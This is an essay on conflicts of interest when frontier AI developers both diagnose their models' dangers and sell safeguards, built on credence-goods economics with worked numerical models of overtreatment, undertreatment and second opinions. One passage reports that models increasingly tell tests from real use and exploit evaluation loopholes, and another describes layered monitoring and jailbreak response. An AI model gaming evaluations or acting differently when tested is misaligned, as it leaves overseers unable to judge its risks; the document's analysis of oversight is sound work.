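# Separating risk diagnosis from the sale of safeguards in frontier AI

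## Who tests frontier AI for danger, and who sells the safeguards

A garage that both inspects and repairs cars has a conflict of interest, because it can sell a repair for every fault it reports and most customers cannot check whether the fault was real. In 1992 California's Department of Consumer Affairs accused the retailer Sears, then the largest operator of repair shops in the state, of exploiting this conflict. After an 18-month undercover investigation, the department alleged that Sears had charged undercover agents an average of $223 for unnecessary repairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sears to Repair Image With $46 Million in Coupons* (1992). Mechanics and the service advisers who dealt with customers worked on commission. One employee described instructions to sell $147 worth of parts and service per hour, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sears Offered Prizes, Trips*.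 Sears denied wrongdoing but settled for up to $46.6 million in coupons and dropped its sales quotas.

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier developers, are in a similar position. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test their own systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They also decide how much danger is acceptable, choose the measures to contain it, and in some markets sell protection against the same dangers. Customers, regulators and the public mostly have to trust their diagnosis.

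The garage analogy needs one correction, because a garage earns money by finding faults, while a developer that simply wants to release its product earns money when tests find no danger. A company's conflict of interest can therefore push it to exaggerate a danger or play it down, depending on what it sells.

### Credence goods

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge them. Clothes are a search good, because a shopper can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, with car repairs as their typical example. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) write in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that the buyer of such a good can observe how well off he is afterwards but cannot judge whether he received the type or quality he needed. An expert diagnoses what the buyer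 needs and then supplies the treatment.

An expert can overtreat, undertreat or overcharge a customer. Overtreatment is a costlier remedy than the problem requires. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a whole engine when the motor needs only an adjustment. The car runs again, and the driver notices no difference except in the bill. Undertreatment is a remedy too weak to solve the problem, so the driver pays and the car still does not work. Overcharging is billing for a remedy that was never supplied, such as a new filter that nobody fitted. At first overcharging only moves money from customer to mechanic, but it becomes wasteful once wary drivers put off repairs they need.

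Garages also pass cars that should fail. British officials who re-examined cars after their compulsory annual roadworthiness test, the MOT, found that 10.7% of the cars that passed in 2023–24 should have failed, according to What Car?'s *MOT testers pass 2.9 million unroadworthy cars*. The figure does not show why the testers passed them.

In the AI case, diagnosis means assessing how dangerous a system is. The treatment is a safeguard, such as a filter, restricted access, a delayed release or a security product. A developer overtreats if it imposes restrictions or sells protection that the real danger does not warrant. It undertreats if its filter is too weak, and it overcharges if it bills for monitoring it does not carry out.

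AI safeguards are in one respect harder to judge than car repairs. A driver whose brakes still fail knows that the repair was bad, but an AI system with a weak safeguard may run for a year without a disaster because nobody skilled has tried to misuse it. Dulleck and colleagues distinguish a second branch of the literature, on goods whose quality stays hidden even after use, such as tuna that may or may not have been caught by dolphin-friendly methods. AI safeguards resemble both kinds of good, because the public does not know which safeguard it needs and may not find out whether the one it got was good enough.

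### How a developer assesses its own model

Most of the procedure follows a document that the developer writes for itself, usually called a frontier safety framework. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 experts.

The developer first chooses which dangers to look for and how much capability should trigger new safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two such thresholds, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches High, the company does not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had given that rating.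 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model received the rating because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it would significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it could replace the few specialists able to develop new kinds. It crosses the third if it is so widely relied on, and so able to act on its own, that it could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. It crosses the fourth if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automated research.

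The next step is to run the tests, often called capability evaluations. Testers have to draw out the model's best performance, since a weak attempt makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's web page about the policy still includes a review of the company's own lapses from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). Some of Anthropic's evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model many attempts and keeping the best one. The company thought the risk of a seriously misleading result was low.

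Testing has since become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". An uncertain diagnosis does not always favour the developer. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to build biological weapons.

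Safeguards come in layers. Anthropic's 2024 plan, drawn up mainly against weapons misuse, had four:

- vetting of customers who want looser restrictions
- automated filters that check requests and answers as they pass
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans the traffic and hands anything suspicious to a stronger one
- a rapid-response procedure for jailbreaks, the tricks users find for getting round the other layers

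OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, starts earlier in a model's life. The company keeps models in isolated computing environments during research and monitors them closely while its own staff use them. Protection against public misuse comes after that.

Company executives then decide whether all this is enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment. They need explicit approval from the board and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust only when their case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose the same risks anyway.

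As the last step, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with sensitive passages removed, and shares the full text with at least 200 employees. Its policy requires outside review if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and so much has been removed from the report that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The company's own officers and governing bodies decide whether both conditions are met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time.

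Developers can also change the standards they apply to their own models. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but the February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, just as Astra approached the Critical threshold. Astra still received the higher rating two weeks later, so any temptation to relax the threshold did not spare that model.

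### Four commercial arrangements

**A developer safeguards its own model at its own expense.** This is the ordinary case, and it includes Anthropic's filters and the safeguards Google puts on its Gemini models under its own framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, and that a spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers. Safeguards can also delay the developer's releases. If the developer underestimates the danger, the victims are mostly people who never bought anything from it, so the natural worry is undertreatment, meaning safeguards that are too weak. Employees are best placed to notice this. Customers notice the opposite mistake, because a filter that blocks a harmless request annoys them at once, and they can take their business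 elsewhere. The developer therefore hears much more about safeguards that are too strict than about ones that are too weak, at least until someone gets hurt.

**A developer sells security products to others.** On November 5, 2026, about two months after the Astra rating, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed a new product, GPT-6 Cyber, which the company describes as an advance in cybersecurity agents. Google's cloud business sells Model Armor, a service that screens what goes into and comes out of a customer's AI system. Buyers pay for these products, and a developer's warning about AI-assisted attacks also gives them a reason to buy. If the warning is exaggerated, they spend money unnecessarily. If the product does not work, they and the people whose data they hold are left open to attack. Buyers can check whether a flaw that a security agent finds in their software is real, but they have little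 way of learning whether an attacker would ever have found it. The timing of GPT-6 Cyber is no evidence that OpenAI inflated Astra's rating, because a model that really is dangerous raises the demand for defence just as much.

**A developer sells restricted access to a model it calls dangerous.** Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but give only a limited group of testers its full cyber capabilities. Anthropic had limited access to its Claude Mythos model earlier in the year, and its general policy allows trusted users exemptions from some filters. Restricting access is a safeguard, but it also makes the product scarce, so where the developer charges the selected customers, its diagnosis of danger helps support the price. If the developer overstates the danger, the defenders it turns away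 are among those harmed, because they must protect their systems with weaker tools. Understating the danger or admitting the wrong customer harms whoever a customer then attacks. Admitted customers, unlike the general public, can compare the model with the developer's claims, but they have some reason to be discreet because they depend on the developer's goodwill to keep their access.

**An evaluation firm also sells mitigation.** This arrangement is the closest to a garage that inspects cars and also sells the repairs. Gray Swan AI, an American security company, tests language models by attacking them and also sells a filter, Cygnal, that is meant to block such attacks. The client pays for both, and an alarming test result helps sell the filter. Exaggerated findings waste the client's money, while much of the harm from a missed weakness falls on the client's users. A client can usually replay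 a reported attack to confirm that the weakness exists, but it needs a second tester with no safeguards to sell to judge whether the weakness matters in practice and whether a cheaper remedy would do. Anthropic requires reviewers of its Risk Reports to be free of conflicts of interest. Its criteria specify financial stakes in Anthropic and close personal ties to its staff, but do not mention selling safeguards.

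### The complaint against self-assessment, and the case for it

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, published in November 2026, Singhal (2026), a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects that the developer picks the risk categories, sets the thresholds and then judges its own mitigations sufficient. He starts from an international engineering standard that defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where society's current values determine what is tolerable. He argues that frontier frameworks instead measure whether a model stays within limits set by its developer. Meta, for example, undertakes to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable.

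Legislation has done little to change this arrangement. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which Singhal believes reinforces the arrangement. In a governance framework addressing the California law and the European Union's code of practice, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

Singhal's complaint is about who may decide what risk other people should run. It would hold even if every safeguard worked, a question he leaves open. The complaint is therefore not evidence that any developer has slanted a risk diagnosis.

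The best reason for leaving the work to developers is that they know the system best. They trained it, they hold the data and the unreleased versions, and they can test it months before an outsider sees it. Finding out how a model fails is also a large part of fixing it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call the savings from having one party both diagnose and treat "economies of scope". For example, a mechanic who has taken an engine apart to find the fault can repair it with less extra work. There is also no mature profession to take over from developers. Anthropic observes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the kind of outside review it wants.

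This is a strong argument for having developers run tests and build filters, but a much weaker one for letting them decide how much risk is acceptable. Knowing a model's internals gives an engineer no special insight into what chance of an epidemic the public should accept. The developer's superior knowledge also makes its diagnosis hard to check. Anthropic concedes much of this, writing that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. These third parties would still get most of their evidence from the developers.

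## The basic credence-goods model, worked through with numbers

A mechanic who both diagnoses a fault and sells the repair can lie, but she gains from lying only under some prices and rules. Economists use a small model to work out which ones. Its main result is that, under certain conditions, a seller who cares only about money will choose prices that leave her no reason to lie.

### From 1973 to a common framework

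In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Darby and Karni asked how much cheating a market for credence goods would produce. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer recount the argument, a firm that prescribes unnecessary work earns more from each customer who accepts it but drives more customers to try elsewhere. The firm therefore cheats until a little more fraud would no longer raise its expected profit. This account assumes fixed prices, and that assumption matters a good deal.

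According to Dulleck and colleagues, there were about two dozen theoretical papers on credence goods by 2009, with results that seemed to conflict. Sellers sometimes overcharge in a 1987 model by Carolyn Pitchik and Andrew Schotter, but in a 1997 model by Winand Emons they are honest, and the only waste comes from having too many or too few of them.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer traced much of the conflict to assumptions that authors had often left unstated. Every paper they surveyed gave the buyer exactly one of two protections. In Emons's model, buyers can see which repair they received, so the seller cannot bill for work she did not do, but she can still do the wrong work. In Pitchik and Schotter's model, buyers cannot see the repair, but it always solves the problem, so the seller can cheat only on the bill. The papers found different kinds of fraud because their assumptions ruled out others.

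Dulleck and Kerschbamer then built a single model in which each of the two protections can be present or absent. The numbers here come from a simplified version that Dulleck and colleagues designed for a laboratory experiment.

### The rules of the game

A buyer has a problem that is either minor or serious. A seller offers a minor treatment, which cures only a minor problem, and a major treatment, which cures either kind.

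| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| h | probability that the problem is serious | 0.5 |
| v | value of a cure to the buyer | 10 |
| c₁ | seller's cost of the minor treatment | 2 |
| c₂ | seller's cost of the major treatment | 6 |
| p₁ | price of the minor treatment | the seller chooses |
| p₂ | price of the major treatment, never below p₁ | the seller chooses |
| o | outside option: what each party gets if they do not trade | 1.6 |

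The game runs in this order:

1. The seller posts p₁ and p₂, which must be whole numbers from 1 to 11.
2. The buyer sees both prices and enters or leaves. If he leaves, each party gets 1.6 and the game ends.
3. If he enters, the seller learns whether his problem is minor or serious. He does not.
4. She supplies one of the two treatments.
5. She charges one of the two prices.

A cured buyer gets 10 minus the price he paid, and an uncured buyer loses the price he paid. The seller earns the price minus the cost of whatever she supplied. Both are risk-neutral and care only about their own money, and each knows this about the other.

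Of the four combinations of problem and treatment, only a minor treatment for a serious problem leaves the buyer uncured. This is also the only case in which he learns both what he needed and what he got.

An honest seller would spend 2 on half her buyers and 6 on the other half, an average of 4, to produce a cure worth 10. Honest trade would therefore give the buyer and seller 6 to divide on average, compared with a combined 3.2 if they don't trade.

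### With no protection, nobody trades

We can predict the outcome by working backwards from the seller's last move. If nothing restrains her, she charges p₂ whichever treatment she supplied. She also supplies the minor treatment every time, because it costs her 4 less than the major one.

The buyer foresees this. The minor treatment will cure him half the time, so a visit is worth 5 to him before he pays. He wants at least 1.6 left after paying, so he will pay at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers. At a price of 3 the seller earns 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the 1.6 she gets by doing nothing, so she doesn't sell and the market collapses.

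A seller who always undertreats produces cures worth 5 at a cost of 2, which leaves 3 to divide. The two parties can have 3.2 without trading, so no price could satisfy both, and this result is not caused by rounding. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare the outcome to George Akerlof's 1970 "lemons" model of the used-car market, in which the fear of bad cars can destroy the trade in good ones. Nobody is cheated in the collapsed market, but cures that honest sellers could have provided are lost because buyers were too wary to pay for them.

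A market without protection can also survive while leaving some buyers undertreated. Suppose a cure were worth 12. A visit to the same dishonest seller would then be worth 6, the buyer would pay 4, and the seller would earn 2, enough to keep her in business. She would give every buyer the minor treatment, so those with a serious problem would go home uncured. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove more generally that when buyers value a cure highly enough, they keep buying from experts whom they expect to undertreat them. The number of willing customers is therefore no evidence that the treatment is adequate.

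### A liability rule

In the model, a liability rule makes it impossible for the seller to supply the minor treatment for a serious problem. This is much stronger than a legal duty to pay damages, under which a seller can still undertreat and hope that nobody sues.

The seller still charges p₂ every time, since the buyer cannot see what she supplied, but now she treats everyone correctly. The rule forces her to use the major treatment on serious problems, and she has no reason to use it on minor ones, because it would cost her 4 more without raising the bill. The buyer, certain of a cure, will pay up to 8.4, so she sets p₂ at 8. Her costs average 4, so she earns 4 on average and the buyer keeps 2.

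Overcharging remains, since if she lists the minor treatment at 5, she will supply it and charge 8. The buyer expected this and looked only at the higher price when he decided to enter, so the overcharging neither surprises him nor wastes anything. Because she never charges the lower price, there is in effect a single price. It works like insurance, with buyers paying 8 whether they have a minor problem that costs 2 to treat or a serious one that costs 6.

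Dulleck and Kerschbamer see something similar in American health maintenance organisations, which provide medical care to each member at a fixed price. They also mention complaints that these organisations often give cheap treatment to patients who need expensive treatment, and that some have obtained relief from liability. A provider paid a fixed price has no reason to exaggerate a diagnosis, but without a liability rule it profits from understating the problem.

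Real liability rules also fall short of the model's perfect one. A poor car repair may hold for a few weeks before it fails. A longer liability period will cover that failure, but it will also cover breakdowns the mechanic didn't cause and give the driver less reason to look after the car. In medicine, many correct treatments fail, so a patient's continued illness doesn't prove that his doctor undertreated him.

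### Verifiability and equal margins

Verifiability means that the buyer can see and prove which treatment he received, so the seller can charge only for what she supplied. The buyer still does not know whether he needed the treatment. A driver who asks for the old part back is trying to verify that it was replaced, but the part may have come from another car, or he may not be able to tell an oil filter from an air filter.

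Verifiability makes overcharging impossible. The seller's profit now depends on which treatment she supplies, so she compares her margins, p₁ − c₁ on the minor treatment and p₂ − c₂ on the major one. Three price lists show how these margins can affect her choice.

| Prices posted (minor, major) | Seller's margins | What she supplies | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
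| 3 and 6 | 1 and 0 | always the minor treatment | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 8 | 1 and 2 | always the major treatment | 2 | 2 |
| 6 and 10 | 4 and 4 | the treatment the buyer needs | 2 | 4 |

At prices of 3 and 6, the minor treatment is more profitable, so she undertreats every buyer with a serious problem. At 3 and 8, the major treatment is more profitable, so she gives it to everyone. This cures every buyer, but half of them receive a treatment that costs 4 more than the one they needed. At 6 and 10, the difference between the prices equals the difference between the costs, so she earns 4 either way. The buyer can believe her diagnosis because she gains nothing by misreporting it.

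The seller chooses prices of 6 and 10 out of self-interest. The buyer knows her costs, so he can work out from the prices how she will behave, and he pays only for the treatment he expects. He gains 2 under each price list, so any waste comes out of the seller's profit. Overtreatment wastes 2 per buyer on average, which reduces her profit from 4 to 2, and undertreatment wastes 3, which reduces it to 1. With equal margins she earns the same from either treatment, so the buyer has reason to trust her diagnosis and she can charge for it.

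Her margin is v − o − [(1 − h)c₁ + hc₂], the value of a cure minus the buyer's outside option and the average cost of correct treatment. Here that is 10 − 1.6 − 4 = 4.4, or about 4. Competition would shrink the margin but keep it equal across the two treatments, so buyers would get more of the gains from trade and she would still treat correctly.

This result also casts doubt on the steady level of fraud in Darby and Karni's model. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that this kind of overtreatment persists only because prices are fixed. If sellers can set their own prices and buyers can see the treatment, the fraud disappears.

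If the buyer has both protections, the seller can price more freely. The liability rule already prevents undertreatment, so a larger margin on the minor treatment does no harm. Prices of 7 and 9, or of 8 and 8, earn her the same average profit as 6 and 10. A taxi ride comes close to this case. The meter records the distance and the passenger pays on arrival, so the remaining danger is a detour. A fixed starting charge makes short trips relatively profitable, so the driver has a reason to finish the trip and look for the next passenger.

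### How much weight equal margins can bear

Equal margins make the seller financially indifferent between treating customers honestly and cheating them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer therefore have to assume that an indifferent seller gives the right treatment, and that everyone knows she will. They consider this assumption mild, since a slight dislike of mistreating people would have the same effect.

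A bigger worry is how sensitive the result is to small price changes. If the price of the major treatment rises from 10 to 11, a purely selfish seller overtreats everyone with a minor problem, and if it falls to 9, she undertreats everyone with a serious one. Real sellers are unlikely to be so sensitive, and the people who played this game for money did not follow the theory so closely, but the buyer's trust still depends on prices that match costs exactly.

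Dulleck and Kerschbamer raise an objection from everyday experience. Suppose a car needs either a new fuse or a new engine. Equal margins would require the garage to make as much profit on the fuse as on the engine, and drivers would complain bitterly about the price of the fuse. Garages therefore have to take small profits on small jobs, so they are still tempted to sell an engine, even if the driver can see the engine and refuses to pay until the car runs.

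A busy garage may escape this problem. If it has more work than it can handle, profit per hour matters more than profit per job, so an engine, which takes longer to fit, can carry a larger margin without being more profitable per hour. Many repair shops set standard times for each job and charge a uniform hourly rate, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer read as possible evidence of equal margins. They advise customers to choose an expert with a long queue. Even then, a percentage commission can bring the problem back, because staff paid that way, as at Sears, earn more from the larger repair whatever the firm earns on it.

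### What fails when the assumptions fail

The honest outcome depends on three conditions. Buyers must be alike in their risk of a serious problem and in the value they place on a cure. A buyer must stay with the expert who diagnosed him. And there must be either a liability rule or verifiability, because with neither, the market collapses or experts undertreat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that the first condition, strictly speaking, never holds in practice.

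When buyers differ, a seller with market power can profit by giving some of them worse advice. Suppose treatment is verifiable and half the buyers have a 0.5 chance of a serious problem while the other half have a 0.9 chance, and the seller cannot tell them apart. If she charges 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one, high-risk buyers would pay 9.6 on average, so they stay away. She could serve everybody honestly at 4 and 8, earning 2 from each buyer, but she earns more by offering two price lists. Low-risk buyers choose the list of 6 and 10 and get an honest diagnosis, and she earns 4 from each. High-risk buyers choose a list of 3 and 8, under which she earns 2 from each by giving them all the major treatment, though one in ten does not need it. If buyers have the same risk but value a cure differently, she undertreats those who value it least.

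Buyers who already know what is wrong with them cause a related difficulty. At prices of 6 and 10, a buyer who knew his problem was serious would have to pay 10 for a cure worth 10, so he would not buy. Schwarz's (2020) lecture slides, *Credence Goods*, describe a model in which the seller gives up equal margins once there are many such buyers. The uninformed buyers then have no reason to trust her, and they leave. Educating some customers can therefore make the market work worse for the rest.

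The second condition, that a buyer stays with one expert, matters less if treatment is verifiable, because equal margins keep the seller honest even if the buyer can leave. With a liability rule alone, a rival can undercut the single price of 8 by offering only the minor treatment, and so attract the buyers with minor problems who have been subsidising the others. Buyers with serious problems then pay for two diagnoses, one from the rival and one from the seller who treats them. In the competitive version of the model, this happens when a diagnosis costs less than (1 − h)(c₂ − c₁), which is 2 with these numbers. Models of second opinions start from this possibility.

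Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, point out that the seller also has to commit in advance to provide each service at its posted price. Suppose treatment is verifiable, but the seller has fixed only the price of the minor treatment and names a price for an upgrade after the diagnosis. A buyer who doesn't believe her recommendation still thinks there is an even chance that his problem is serious. The upgrade raises his expected value from 5 to 10, so he will pay up to 5 extra for it. It costs her 4, so she can charge 5 and gain 1 on every upgrade, and she therefore recommends one to everybody.

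More recent work finds cheating even when buyers are identical. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) studies a single seller bound by a liability rule. The buyer cannot see the treatment, but he can pay to check the seller's recommendation before accepting it, perhaps with an AI diagnostic tool. Some cheating must persist, because if the seller never cheated, the buyer would stop checking and cheating would become profitable.

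In this model, buyers gain only when checking has an intermediate price. The seller then has to discount the major treatment to make checking worthwhile, and the buyer keeps the discount. Buyers gain nothing when checking is prohibitively expensive. They also gain nothing when it is free, because they will check anyway, so the seller offers no discount and takes the whole benefit. Kim's result applies where the major treatment costs more than a cure is worth to the average undiagnosed buyer. It would not hold with the numbers above, where the treatment costs 6 and the cure is worth 10.

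The model also assumes that the buyer knows the seller's costs, since otherwise he cannot compare her margins. A seller whose treatments cost her 1 and 7 could post the trustworthy-looking prices of 6 and 10. She would then earn 5 on the minor treatment and 3 on the major one, so she would profit from undertreating. Schwarz reports a 2016 model by Hilger with two such types of seller, in which no equilibrium has both types treating all their customers correctly.

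The diagnosis must also be accurate. Suppose the seller's test is right with probability q, whether the problem is major or minor. If she follows the test, she creates an average value of 5 + 5q at an average cost of 4. If she ignores it and gives everyone the major treatment, she creates a value of 10 at a cost of 6. Following the test is better only if q exceeds 0.6. Below that level, an honest seller would give everyone the costlier treatment, and an outsider could easily mistake her caution for fraud. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out danger may have been in the same position.

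### Buyers who never find out

So far, an undertreated buyer has at least noticed that his problem persists. Another strand of the literature, which also goes back to Darby and Karni, covers goods such as dolphin-friendly tuna, where buyers can't tell even afterwards whether they got what they paid for. These buyers know what they want, so the seller has nothing to diagnose, but she is tempted to deliver the ordinary product at the premium price.

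Hidden outcomes weaken some protections more than others. A liability rule cannot operate if nobody can observe that the treatment failed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that reputation may keep experts honest where formal rules are weak, but it has the same problem, because a customer who does not know that he was undertreated cannot warn others.

The equal-margin argument holds up better because it does not require the buyer to observe whether the problem was cured. He has to know the prices and costs and see which treatment he received. With organic food or clean electricity, he cannot see what he received, so somebody would have to inspect the farm or power station for him.

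## Models of separated diagnosis and of second opinions

In the basic model, one seller diagnoses the buyer's problem and then treats it. The buyer may instead get a second opinion from another seller, or start with someone who only diagnoses problems. Either way, a false diagnosis becomes less profitable, but two experts may have to examine the same problem. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common cheating is, how much effort a good diagnosis takes and who pays the second expert.

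### How other sellers restrain a dishonest one

Suppose that law or custom fixes the prices, as in Pitchik and Schotter's model. The liability rule guarantees every buyer a cure, but buyers cannot see which treatment they received. As before, half of all problems are serious, and the minor treatment costs the seller 2 and the major one 6. The minor treatment sells for 3 and the major one for 6.

A seller who truthfully reports a minor problem is sure to earn 1. If she calls the problem major, supplies the minor treatment and charges for the major one, she earns 4 when the buyer accepts and nothing otherwise. She therefore earns more on average by lying if more than a quarter of her customers would accept.

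As in Kim's model, sellers cannot all be honest, because buyers would then stop checking. In the equilibrium that Dulleck and Kerschbamer reconstruct, sellers sometimes lie and buyers sometimes go elsewhere. If each visit costs the buyer 0.45, for example, sellers lie to one in four customers with minor problems, and more than nine in ten buyers who hear bad news on their first visit seek a second opinion. It is also possible that every seller lies. A second opinion is then useless, so nobody seeks one and the lying continues.

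The outcome changes when sellers can set their own prices. Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, showed that buyers' search can then lead sellers to specialise in different levels of service. The result requires a liability rule, treatments that buyers cannot see, several competing sellers and a diagnosis that costs the buyer little. Suppose each diagnosis costs the buyer 1, including his time and the seller's fee.

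1. Competing sellers begin by charging everyone 4, the average cost of correct treatment. With the diagnosis, each buyer pays 5.
2. A rival offers the minor treatment for 2.50 and sends serious cases away. A buyer who tries her first pays 1 for the diagnosis. Half the time he then pays 2.50, and half the time he pays 1 for another diagnosis and 4 for treatment elsewhere. His average cost is 4.75, so he prefers to start with her.
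3. The other sellers now see only serious cases, which cost them 6 and bring in 4. They raise their price to 6.
4. Competition among the minor specialists lowers their price to 2.

The specialists have no reason to lie. They post a price above 7 for the major treatment, which no buyer will pay because the same treatment is available elsewhere for 7, including the second diagnosis. A specialist who exaggerates a minor problem therefore loses the customer, and the liability rule prevents her from playing down a serious one.

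Nobody gets the wrong treatment, but buyers now pay 5.50 on average instead of 5 because half of them need two diagnoses. Buyers would be better off if they all had to stay with the first seller they visited, but each one gains by shopping around. Dulleck and Kerschbamer repeat Wolinsky's example of backyard garages that do only small repairs and certified dealers that do all kinds. Where diagnosis is too expensive for buyers to shop around, Wolinsky expects reputation to matter more.

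### What a second opinion is worth

Overtreatment requires different assumptions, because a seller whose customers cannot see the treatment would rather overcharge them than overtreat them. Suppose that drivers can see which repair they receive, and that garages charge a fixed price of 3 for a minor repair and 8 for a major one. Garages earn 1 on a minor repair and 2 on a major one, so they have a reason to recommend the major repair. Some garages are honest anyway and others recommend the major repair to everybody, but drivers cannot tell them apart.

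Suppose 40% of garages are dishonest and half of drivers have a serious problem. Out of 100 drivers, the 50 with a serious problem hear that they need the major repair, and so do 20 of the 50 with a minor problem. A driver who gets this recommendation therefore has a 20 in 70 chance of not needing the repair. Another garage chosen at random will correct the mistake 60% of the time, which helps 12 of the 70 drivers. Each of the 12 saves 5, so a second opinion saves an average of 0.86 across the 70. An adviser who diagnoses correctly and sells no repairs would help all 20, for an average saving of 1.43.

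| Share of garages that always recommend the major repair | Chance that the minor repair would be enough | Expected saving from another garage's opinion | Expected saving from an adviser who sells no repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 29% | 0.86 | 1.43 |
| 80% | 44% | 0.44 | 2.22 |
| All | 50% | 0 | 2.50 |

If a second diagnosis costs 1, a driver should not get one from another garage at any of these levels of cheating, but he should pay an independent adviser if 40% or more of garages cheat. Another garage's opinion is most useful when cheating is moderately common. When every garage cheats, it is worthless, and an independent opinion is worth the most.

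A second opinion saves the driver more than it saves society. An unnecessary major repair costs him an extra 5, of which 4 is wasted work and parts and 1 is profit for the garage. At 40% cheating, a second garage's opinion saves 0.69 in real resources. If that opinion costs 0.75, the driver gains by asking for it even though the extra diagnosis uses more resources than it saves.

These figures do not account for changes in the garages' behaviour. A garage that expects drivers to check may stop cheating, which would also benefit drivers who never check. Counting only the unnecessary repairs that second opinions catch would miss this deterrent effect.

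The example also favours selective checks. If every driver had to see an independent adviser and the garage then had to repeat the diagnosis before starting work, the extra diagnoses would cost 100 for every 100 drivers. With 40% of garages dishonest, this would prevent 20 unnecessary repairs, saving 80. Independently checking only recommendations for major repairs would prevent the same 20 at a cost of 70. The other drivers don't need a check because overtreatment is the only danger in this example. Where sellers undertreat, the buyers who need a check are those told that the cheap remedy is enough, and they may be reluctant to pay for a second opinion on good news.

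A reform that makes second opinions only somewhat cheaper could increase cheating. Cao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (2026), model buyers who visit sellers one after another and revise their beliefs about their own problem as they go. Some buyers can search for free, while others incur a cost for each visit. As that cost falls, cheating and prices can both rise, although a sufficiently low cost forces all sellers to be honest.

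Two honest experts may also disagree because one has made a mistake. *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets* (Baumann and Rasch, 2023) finds that when experts have trouble identifying minor problems, better diagnosis may lead to more fraud, which can cancel the benefit.

### When a good diagnosis takes effort

These models assume that an expert who looks at a problem learns what it is. But a real diagnosis can take hours of work that the buyer never sees, so an expert may be tempted to guess instead.

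Equal margins do not remove the seller's temptation to guess instead of diagnosing. At prices of 6 and 10, the seller in the basic model earns 4 on either treatment. If a proper diagnosis takes effort she values at 1, she nets 3 by doing it and 4 by guessing. Bester and Dahm make the general point in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* that a seller with equal margins has no financial reason to find out what the buyer needs.

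Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003), in *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, ask whether competition can supply the missing incentive to work hard on a diagnosis. In their model, each buyer needs one particular service and all the services cost the same to provide, so there is no overtreatment and an expert who knows which service the buyer needs has no reason to hide it. The buyer cannot see how hard an expert worked or make payment depend on whether the service succeeds, but he can compare several experts' diagnoses and prices.

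Comparing experts' answers gives them a reason to diagnose carefully, because two careful experts will usually name the same service and a guess will seldom match a careful diagnosis. Suppose that a careful diagnosis costs the expert 1 and raises her chance of getting the job from 20% to 70%. The effort is worthwhile only if she makes a profit of at least 2 on the job. Price competition reduces that profit, and if the profit falls to 1, she is better off guessing.

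Pesendorfer and Wolinsky find that competition does not achieve the best result possible when effort is hidden, and that limiting price competition would improve welfare. In an earlier working paper, they studied several kinds of contract and found none that achieved that result. In some cases, buyers and experts gained nothing from trading. The argument for limiting price competition depends on buyers still comparing opinions, since a high price alone would reward a guess as much as a careful diagnosis.

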